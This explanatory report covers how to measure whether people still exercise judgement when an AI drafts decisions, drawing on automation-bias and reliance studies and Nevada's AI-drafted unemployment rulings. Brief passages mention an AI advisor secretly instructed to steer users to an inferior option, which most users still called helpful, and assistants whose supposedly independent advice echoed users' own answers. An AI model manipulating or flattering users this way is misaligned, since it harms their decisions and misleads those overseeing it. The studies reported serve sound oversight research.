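# Measuring whether people still make AI-assisted decisions

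## What it means to make a decision with AI advice, and why the acceptance rate cannot show it

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person formally decides. Hospitals, banks and public agencies use this arrangement, which practitioners often call having a "human in the loop". It rests on the assumption that the person adds a check on errors, a judgement of their own, or accountability for the result. Whether a given person does so is an empirical question, and the usual records of such work are rarely enough to answer it.

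Unemployment appeals in Nevada show why. When someone appeals a decision about benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing and writes a ruling. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes a new process in which a Google-run AI tool reviews the hearing and documents, checks the relevant law and drafts the ruling, which the referee must then sign. Officials expect drafting to take about five minutes and human review another 10 to 30. In an award application, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the state's employment agency, DETR, promises that referees "retain full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case". As evidence of success, the agency cites decisions up to 75% faster, federal timeliness benchmarks and an unquantified improvement in consistency, none of which measures what the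 referees do with the drafts.

A referee who signs a ruling denying benefits may have reached that conclusion at the hearing, before any draft existed. She may have been undecided, read the draft closely and found it persuasive. She may have skimmed it, and would have signed the opposite ruling just as readily. Or she may have thought it was wrong but had no time to write another. The file shows the same signed text in all four cases, but few people would say the decision was equally hers in each.

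### The basic terms

*AI advice* is a recommendation, ranking, score or argument that an AI system gives to the person who formally decides. In Nevada, it is the draft ruling. The *initial judgement* is what the person would decide, recorded before they see the advice, and the *final decision* is what they decide afterwards. *Ground truth* is an independent standard for scoring a decision right or wrong, such as a biopsy result for a cancer diagnosis. The *acceptance rate* is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI advice. A referee who signs 80 of 100 drafts unchanged has an acceptance rate of 80%.

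Agreement is easily treated as ground truth. Nevada's contract required a 90% success rate, which, as The Nevada Independent explains, meant that state workers judged the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. Agreement between worker and tool counts here as evidence that the tool is accurate. Once the tool is in use, agreement between referee and tool could just as easily count as evidence that the referee has exercised judgement. Agreement cannot support both conclusions unless evidence independent of the tool supports one of them.

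A person's decision can match the AI's advice without being influenced by it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that without a record of the person's initial judgement, an evaluator cannot tell whether they recognised good advice or already held the same view. They therefore ask people to decide, show them the advice, and ask them to decide again. However, recording an initial judgement may itself improve the behaviour under study. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced their over-reliance on it.

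### Three reviewers with one acceptance rate

Suppose an AI system advises on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them. Each case has two possible answers, grant or deny, so overriding the advice produces the right decision exactly when the advice is wrong. Three reviewers each accept 80 of the 100 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Acceptance rate | Correct final decisions |
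|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Indiscriminate | 64 | 16 | 80% | 68% |
| Misled | 60 | 20 | 80% | 60% |

The discerning reviewer overrides exactly the 20 wrong recommendations. The indiscriminate reviewer accepts four-fifths of the right recommendations and four-fifths of the wrong ones, as would be expected from choosing at random. This reviewer makes 68 correct decisions by accepting 64 right recommendations and overriding 4 wrong ones. The misled reviewer does worse than random choice because all 20 overrides reject right recommendations.

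With these numbers, an acceptance rate of 80% is compatible with any accuracy between 60% and 100%. A higher or lower acceptance rate does not reliably indicate better or worse decisions either. A clerk who signed all 100 recommendations unread would get 80 right, more than either the indiscriminate or the misled reviewer. Auditors who treat frequent corrections as a sign of vigilance can make the same mistake, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight.

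The problem also appears in experiments. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of presenting advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of trials. Appropriate reliance, meaning that participants followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, rose from 61.8% of trials with the plainest presentation to 66.9% with the richest. The presentations changed how often participants followed the AI but had no such effect on how well they told right advice from wrong. Following a mostly right system more often raises participants' scores even if their judgement does not improve, and someone who followed it every time would have scored 75%.

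### What the acceptance rate mixes together

Studying AI-assisted decisions requires separating four things. *Outcome quality* is how good the final decisions are, whether a person or the AI produced them. *Reliance calibration* is how consistently the person follows advice when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. The person's *reasons* are the considerations that actually lead them to an answer, which may differ from those they write down. *Responsibility* includes both control and assigned responsibility. Control is the person's actual power to change the outcome, given their information, time and authority. Assigned responsibility is who must answer for the decision.

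A referee can get good outcomes without calibration. If a tool is right on 95 of 100 appeals, a referee who signs every draft gets 95 right without telling good drafts from bad ones. A referee whose tool is right on only 50 might keep 35 of the 50 good drafts and catch 35 of the 50 bad ones. The second referee does distinguish good drafts from bad ones, but gets only 70 rulings right.

A referee's record does not show whether the reasons she gives are the ones she acted on. She might notice that very short drafts tend to be wrong, override those, and then write a legal justification that played no part in the choice. Her record would look excellent even though her explanations were untrue. Another referee might give her actual reasons and still be mistaken about the law.

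Responsibility without control is perhaps the most familiar combination. Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. A clerk who left a category unchanged therefore did not necessarily agree with it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control while weakening it in practice. The reverse also occurs, as when a referee has ample time and authority but never uses them.

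*Boundary recognition* extends reliance calibration. It means knowing which kinds of case the AI handles unreliably, and noticing when that changes. This is possible only when errors follow a pattern that a person could detect. Schemmer and colleagues call such errors systematic, as opposed to random. During testing, the Nevada tool at times cited an incorrect state law and failed to gather information from all the appeal documents; officials say they have fixed both faults. A referee who knew of the second fault could have read appeals with many documents more closely. She would also have needed to notice when a software update removed the fault or introduced another. A calibration score from 100 past cases does not show whether she knows these things or just had a favorable mix of cases.

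Systematic errors can be hard to spot even though they have a pattern. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations gave no significant protection.

### From trust in automation to appropriate reliance

Engineers met this problem in industrial plants long before software drafted legal rulings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plants where automatic controls ran the process and an operator monitored them. The designers had installed the controls because they did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that the controls were doing it well. When a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge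 whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate to begin with, the operator has no good basis for doing that either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Operators' skills also fade without practice, so they are least prepared in the unusual conditions that require them to take over.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little direction. They argue that users stop paying close attention to repeated approval requests, and that prolonged use wears down the skills needed for checking. This is a position paper, and it describes the evidence for agents in particular as still emerging.

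Part of the problem is what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong directions on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could err and that their gauges could not. On average, they missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong directions. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. An evaluator who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved the aid and missed the new errors that came with it.

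In a follow-up experiment, neither a second crew member nor an on-screen prompt to verify reduced these errors. Teaching participants about automation bias lowered the average number of wrong directions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed unannounced events as often as before.

Expertise only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5% respectively. The researchers simulated the product and made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the results show how susceptible readers can be but do not estimate error rates in clinics.

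Much of this research set out to study trust, which differs from reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour that also depends on workload, time pressure and self-confidence, so a person may follow a tool they distrust, as the Polish clerks may have done, or override one they generally trust. Lee and See also asked whether trust matches what the automation can do, and whether it distinguishes between the automation's functions, which is an early form of the question about boundaries.

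Questionnaires about trust are therefore a poor substitute for observing decisions. Skitka's students estimated that about 82% of their aid's directions were correct, when 94% were, yet they still followed about two in three of the wrong ones. Professionals' descriptions of their own practice need similar caution. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one participant said of AI answers, "I just need to have seen it, but I make the decision". Three others acknowledged cases in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced by the AI's output.

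For a long time, the design goal was to get people to accept more AI advice. Schemmer and colleagues give three reasons why researchers turned away from this goal. AI systems now take on harder tasks and make more frequent and more serious errors. Their designers more often want to help the user than to sell something. And a person and an AI with different strengths can outperform either alone, but only if the person doesn't always defer. Explanations can meet the older goal without improving accuracy. In one experiment that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites, explanations made people accept more of the AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, and the team was no more accurate than when the person saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

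Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the acceptance rate. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found three competing conceptions of it. Eight of the studies also reported how often people agreed with the AI, which Raees and Papangelis say cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices rather than people who do such work for a living.

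### Why involve a person at all

Some researchers would judge AI-assisted decision-making by its results. According to Schemmer and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2008) hold that reliance is appropriate when it improves performance, so if automation is right 99% of the time and the person 50%, the person should always follow it. The case for this view is strong where errors hurt people. A claimant who qualifies for benefits needs the right ruling soon, and gains nothing from a referee whose independent judgement lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%. People can also fail to benefit from a capable system. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone; a later trial found a modest improvement. On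 the outcome view, a person belongs in the process only as long as they catch the system's errors.

Others hold that the person's role has value of its own. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the system build a queue for review but forbids it to reject anyone by itself. A human makes the final decision and can be asked why. The idea is that somebody should be able to answer for refusing a person aid. In the essay *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a developer who builds AI for government, makes a similar point with a birthday greeting. The friend who receives it is delighted until she learns that an AI agent told the sender to write. The message is the same, but it no longer shows that the sender remembered her.

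The two views differ on whether a referee should still decide if the AI were always right. Someone who cares only about outcomes would say no, while someone who values the referee's role could say yes. The second person would have to accept the delay and the referee's mistakes, and would also have to show that the referee actually performs the role. If a referee can explain a decision only by reading the AI's draft aloud, the claimant gets little that the tool could not have given directly.

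The outcome view has trouble with underdetermined decisions, where the evidence supports more than one defensible answer. benjosaur gives the example of public consultations, in which an AI system sorts thousands of responses into themes before officials decide on a policy. Several summaries may be accurate but differ in emphasis, and the one officials receive limits which policies seem reasonable to them. They may then choose freely among those policies, but the system has already helped determine their options, and an evaluator who counts wrong answers would find none.

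## Setting up the evaluation

The evaluator first lists the choices to study. Recording only signed decisions would miss choices that the AI system settled earlier, such as which themes a consultation summary contains. The evaluator then decides when people see the AI's advice, what to compare their decisions with, and whether to run the test in a laboratory or at work.

### Listing the decision points

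A decision point is any choice that two competent people could reasonably make differently and that could change the result. In an unemployment appeal, these include which documents matter, whose account of the dismissal to believe, which legal provision applies, and whether to grant the benefit. Suppose an AI tool drafts a ruling that calls a worker's absences unexcused because it gave no weight to a text message the worker sent to a supervisor. A referee who agrees that unexcused absences justify a denial has exercised judgement about the law, but the tool has determined that the absences were unexcused, and the ruling depends on that fact.

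To build the list, the evaluator can have experienced staff work through several cases without the AI and note each point where they have to make a choice. The evaluator then records the options at each point, whether the AI gave advice on it, and whether the person could see that there was a choice to make. The last item is important with AI agents because an agent that carries out a whole analysis may pick a method without mentioning the alternatives.

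In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a list of this kind in a trial where 50 specialists in causal inference worked with an AI agent whose preferences the researchers had assigned at random. The specialists made four analytical decisions before recommending whether to continue a programme that advised a fictional farming cooperative. One choice, described by Turner (2026) in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating cost. Both options were defensible, and recording only the final recommendation would have hidden that choice.

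An agent's choices may also depend on its instructions. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) tested this by having AI systems estimate the same quantity under prompts that ranged from a neutral description of the hypothesis to open encouragement to search for supporting results. An evaluator should therefore keep a copy of the agent's instructions with the list of decision points.

### When to show the advice

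In a *sequential protocol*, the person records an initial judgement, sees the AI advice and then makes a final decision. In a *concurrent protocol*, the person sees the case and the advice together and decides once.

The sequential protocol yields more information than the concurrent one. It records the initial judgement, the advice and the final decision, which can combine in eight ways if each is either right or wrong. A concurrent protocol records only the advice and the final decision, which can combine in four, so it cannot show whether the advice changed anyone's mind. This is the main reason 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a sequential protocol. Four used a concurrent one, often as part of a larger set of experiments. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that initial judgements let an evaluator calculate how well the person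 would have done alone, and how well an ideal combination of the person's and the AI's information would have done.

An evaluator can also present the advice in stages to measure the effect of each part. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles and asked for an answer before any advice, after the AI's answer, and after an explanation of that answer. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation.

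However, asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice can change how they use it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments at once, and eight saw them only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its assessments at once reported that finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who recorded a diagnosis first.

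Part of that difference could reflect how obvious the findings were, so the researchers also compared findings just above and just below 60% AI confidence, the threshold at which the flag appeared. These findings should look much alike, so a sudden jump in reporting at the threshold is probably due to the flag. They estimated the jump at 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the advice immediately and 11 points for those who had already committed to provisional findings. The second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional findings, or about 5% of those where they and the AI disagreed.

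Diagnosing first seems to have made the radiologists less influenced by both good and bad advice. On the findings where experts agree most, those who diagnosed first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% against 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

Other experiments give different results. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who received advice after making their own diagnosis performed best, and they distinguished right from wrong advice better than those who received it with the case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first (85%) and those who saw it second (82%). However, their trial could reliably detect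 only gaps of about 10 points or more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes hiding the AI's output until an accountant has recorded an estimate, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or entrenches the accountant's own mistakes.

With chatbots, the initial judgement can also change the advice. In a sample of cases from their trial, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI went first and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answers. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) likewise found that people's errors in a ranking task carried over into the assistant's advice. An evaluator should therefore generate the advice in advance, or store the initial judgement where the AI cannot read it.

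A sequential protocol on its own measures only how people decide just after committing to an answer. To learn how they decide in ordinary work, the evaluator can randomly assign some staff to the usual screen and others to the sequential version. The difference between the two groups' final decisions estimates the effect of asking for an initial answer.

### Choosing what to compare

A study needs at least three results: the person alone, the AI alone, and the person with the AI. Leaving one out can make the same data look like a success or a failure. In a second puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and people with AI advice solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, depending on what accompanied the advice. The AI alone scored 60%, so people with advice did much better than people without it, but at best about as well as the AI. In a third experiment,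 on logic questions, the AI again scored 60%. People who saw its explanations scored 72.5%, so they must have corrected some of its errors. The other three groups scored between 47.0% and 55.5%, but nobody in that experiment worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the advice helped or hurt those groups.

The group without AI also needs the same opportunities as the others, including the chance to reconsider its answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources. That score appears to come from the first answers of clinicians who then saw the AI's opinion, so their improvement to 82% combines the effects of the advice and of a second look. Adding a group that reconsidered its answers without advice would separate the two effects.

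Random assignment matters most where people can choose whether to consult the AI. In the first study in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), participants planning events could request the AI's help. Those who did had less confidence in themselves and more in the AI than those who didn't, so any later difference between the two groups might have existed from the start. A second study assigned the advice at random, and receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

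Some evaluators may want a fourth arm that uses a rule to combine judgements the person and the AI have made independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested such a procedure. In a comparison drawing on more than 50,000 human choices, the procedure outperformed people who received AI advice with explanations, except where human accuracy was no better than a coin flip. If an agency's staff do worse with advice than such a rule would, the agency has a reason to change the procedure before blaming the staff.

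### Where to test, and how many cases it takes

Logs of past work are the least expensive source of data. In Nevada, they could show each draft, the referee's edits and how long the referee took to sign. But logs usually don't record what the person thought before seeing the AI's output, and they contain little ground truth because a higher body reviews only contested rulings. A laboratory task provides both and lets the evaluator set the AI's error rate, but participants know that their answers don't affect anyone. Many such tasks also use a simulated AI, as seven of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. A compromise is to seed ordinary work with test cases whose answers are known, so that staff handle them with their usual workload and habits.

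The choice often comes down to numbers. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often referees accept wrong drafts, to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of wrong drafts needed is

n = z² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, d is the margin of 0.10, and p is the true rate at which referees accept wrong drafts. Since p is unknown, the evaluator uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample size, 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 wrong drafts. Correct drafts don't help estimate p, so the number of ordinary cases needed depends on how often the AI errs. The last column assumes 20 minutes of review per case, the middle of the range that Nevada officials expect.

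| AI error rate | Ordinary cases needed for 96 wrong drafts | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 480 | 160 |
| 5% | 1,920 | 640 |
| 1% | 9,600 | 3,200 |

At a 5% error rate, the study would take one referee 16 full working weeks. Somebody would also have to establish the right answer in all 1,920 cases to find the wrong drafts. As the AI improves, its remaining errors become harder to study this way, even though each may do as much harm as before.

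### Planting errors

Evaluators therefore deliberately include errors in the AI's advice. They can choose cases the AI got wrong, alter its output, or write false advice themselves. Cohen and colleagues used the first method, selecting six right and four wrong predictions for each participant and leaving them unaltered. This keeps the errors realistic, whereas an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than those the AI makes. Colombatto and colleagues used the second, deleting one key step from each AI-generated plan. People who relied on the advice tended not to notice the missing step.

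Planting errors makes them more common than they are in practice, which distorts overall accuracy. If a quarter of the drafts in a test are wrong, a referee who keeps 95% of correct drafts and corrects 60% of wrong ones gets about 86% of cases right, while a clerk who signs everything gets 75%. At a real error rate of 5%, the referee gets about 93% right and the clerk 95%. The evaluator can correct for this by reporting the referee's rates on correct and wrong drafts separately, then weighting them by the AI's actual error rate to estimate overall accuracy in practice.

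Weighting the results cannot correct for a change in vigilance. Research on visual search shows that people who meet many errors start looking for them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test with a lot of wrong AI advice may similarly overstate how well reviewers catch errors in their normal work, although the size of the effect could differ because a flawed legal argument is a different kind of target from a tumour.

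For years, airport software has inserted images of weapons into X-rays of real bags during live screening, recorded whether the screener reacts, and then revealed that the weapon was fictitious. This both measures and trains performance. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) found that, in laboratory searches, short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert during later periods when targets were rare. An agency that wants vigilant referees may welcome that effect, but a detection rate measured under such a scheme applies only while the scheme continues. An evaluator who wants to know how referees behave without it should plant errors sparingly and withhold feedback until the study ends. Planting errors at two different rates, assigned to staff at random, would show how strongly their frequency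 affects the result.

### Counting people as well as cases

The figure of 96 is right only if each wrong draft gives independent information. Drafts read by the same referee don't, because a careless referee will tend to accept most of them. Statisticians adjust for this with the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per person and ρ measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's decisions) to 1 (identical). Suppose eight referees each read 12 wrong drafts and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is then 2.1, so the 96 drafts give only as much information as about 46 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 10 points to about 14.5.

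Adding cases cannot fully solve this. However many drafts the eight referees read, their judgements never provide more information than 8/0.1, or 80, independent drafts, still short of 96. If each referee read 12 drafts, the evaluator would need 17 referees to reach 96. The correction can be large. In the study of veterinary radiologists, the 11 who saw the advice immediately made 14,520 judgements and agreed with the AI on 91%. Treating those judgements as independent would give a standard error of about a quarter of a percentage point. Fogliato and colleagues resampled whole participants instead and got 1 point, about four times as much.

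Decisions also cluster by case, since an unusually confusing appeal will mislead many referees. If everyone reads the same few cases, the result may depend more on those cases than on the people. Everett and colleagues therefore controlled for differences between cases as well as between clinicians.

Researchers need many participants, so they tend to use online volunteers, who are cheaper and easier to find than professionals. The studies in Raees and Papangelis's review had about 309 participants on average, but nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Professionals can behave differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience in data science took the same hiring assessment with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions,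 and experts more often gave up some progress to check the agent's work. The stakes can also affect how people use advice. When the veterinary radiologists saw the advice at once, they reported more of the minor findings it flagged (76% against 65%), but hardly more of those that needed urgent care (67% against 65%). A volunteer labelling images of strangers' dogs has less reason to distinguish between the two. Volunteers are useful for finding faults in a test, but an agency has to test referees to learn how its own behave.

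### Consent and debriefing

Planting errors means deceiving people, at least for a time. Participants can consent in advance to a study in which some advice may be wrong, without learning which advice is wrong or how much of it. Colombatto and colleagues told participants that the AI could make mistakes and that they were free to ignore it, but did not tell them that a step was missing.

People may not discover the deception by themselves. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom consulted an AI advisor with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. In financial scenarios, 86.8% and 78.9% of participants called the two manipulative versions helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A general notice that some advice was unreliable would leave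 many of them believing the bad advice they received. Debriefing should identify each manipulated recommendation, give the correct answer and let participants withdraw their data. If colleagues take part at different times, the evaluator may have to wait until the last one has finished before debriefing anyone.

Tests at work raise two more concerns. Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer runs, so the evaluator should keep individual results away from managers and out of performance reviews. Claimants have not agreed to take part, so planted drafts should concern closed or invented appeals, and the system must remove these drafts before a signed ruling can reach anyone.

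## Measuring the quality of the outcome

The simplest measure to calculate from the final decisions and the ground truth is accuracy, the share of decisions that are right. Accuracy shows how well the process serves claimants, but it shows much less about what the referee contributed.

### What accuracy is made of

When a case has two possible answers, a person can end up right by accepting right advice or by overriding wrong advice. Accuracy is therefore

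accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

Here p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right recommendations the person accepts, and b is the share of wrong recommendations the person accepts. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, so a and b are equal. Someone who accepts 70% of the advice gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, of cases right. If a manager then urges staff to trust the tool and acceptance rises to 90%, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, even though the person still cannot tell right advice from wrong.

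When there are more than two possible answers, a person who overrides wrong advice may choose another wrong answer. The evaluator then has to multiply the second term by the share of overrides of wrong advice that lead to the right answer.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use this relationship to separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. Quantity is the acceptance rate. Quality is how well the person chooses which advice to accept. A given AI accuracy and acceptance rate allow only a certain range of final accuracy, and the quality score Q gives the person's position in that range:

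Q = (accuracy − lowest possible accuracy) / (highest possible accuracy − lowest possible accuracy)

For the three reviewers who each accepted 80 of 100 recommendations, accuracy could range from 60% to 100%. The discerning reviewer has a Q of 1, the misled reviewer has a Q of 0, and the indiscriminate reviewer, whose accuracy is 68%, has a Q of 0.2.

Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI that is correct in 70 of 100 cases. People at first accept half its recommendations at random and get 50 cases right. Two kinds of explanation each raise that to 60. With the first, people accept only 30 recommendations, all correct, and override the other 70, including all 30 that are wrong. With the second, they accept 90 recommendations, and the ten they override are all correct. Q is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the two explanations would look equally good in a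 study that reported only accuracy.

Guessing does not always give the same Q, however. The indiscriminate reviewer scored 0.2 rather than 0.5. Random acceptance gives a Q of 1 − p whenever the acceptance rate is at least as high as the AI's accuracy, p. The evaluator should calculate this chance value before interpreting a result. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the AI was right on about 67.4% of cases. Participants accepted 85.9% of its advice and got 61.5% of cases right, which gave them a Q of 0.29. Accepting the same amount of advice at random would have produced 62.5% accuracy and a Q of about 0.33, so these participants chose what to override no better than chance.

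### When a person and an AI beat either alone

Researchers speak of *complementarity* when a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. Some, including Schoeffer and colleagues, require only that they beat the AI. Since a person can change the AI's accuracy only by overriding its advice, that happens when correct overrides outnumber mistaken ones:

(1 − p) × (1 − b) > p × (1 − a)

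Improving on the AI's accuracy becomes harder as the AI gets better. Suppose a referee mistakenly overrides 5% of right drafts. If the tool is right on 80% of appeals, she has to catch more than 20% of the wrong drafts to do better than a clerk who signs everything. If the tool is right on 95%, there are 19 right drafts for every wrong one, and she has to catch more than 95% of the wrong ones. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts less than 80% of its advice cannot improve on it, however well they choose what to override. To meet the stricter definition, the final accuracy must also exceed what the person achieves without AI, which the evaluator has to measure in a separate arm of the study.

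Complementarity also requires the person and the AI to make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and the model Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. The committees were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, so someone who always chose the better of the two answers would have scored 78.0%.

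The researchers then showed people up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons. The committee's overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but its accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong when working alone fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On the other questions, accuracy rose by 7.3 points. People's answers had become more like the AI's, so they had less to add. Shi and colleagues describe this as an observational comparison, so differences between the groups may explain part of the fall.

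### What experiments have found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers converted 370 comparisons into Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but underperformed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23.

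People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people alone scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, though their analysis did not test this.

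Most of those experiments used older systems that sorted cases into categories, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2022–23 studies alone showed no overall effect. The same team has since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports its October 2026 results for generative AI, drawn from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this gap to 0.20. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models in it are probably well behind those now in use.

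Medical studies show why the AI-alone comparison matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that in the trial where access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI assistance raised physicians' adjusted diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%. That is a substantial benefit, but we cannot tell from it whether the physicians did better than the AI would have done alone.

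Some studies find complementarity. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's help scored about 10% higher than the better of the two working alone. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that pooled diagnoses from people and AI systems were more accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different errors. This kind of pooling does not require anyone to judge the AI's advice.

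Conversation may also work better than one-way advice. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Talking to GPT-4o raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and talking to a much weaker model, which scored only 39% alone, raised it by 16. Both models date from 2024. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. In a second dataset, where people received a fixed recommendation and explanation, they did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong. When a conversation contains no single recommendation to accept or override, the accuracy formula does not apply.

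### Why a good outcome does not show involvement

As AI becomes more accurate than people, they have fewer of its errors to correct. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model, scored 68.9%, while majority votes of human participants scored 49.9%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and a rule that chose between their answers by confidence scored just 69.3%. An evaluator who cared only about accuracy would have little reason to keep people involved in the decisions.

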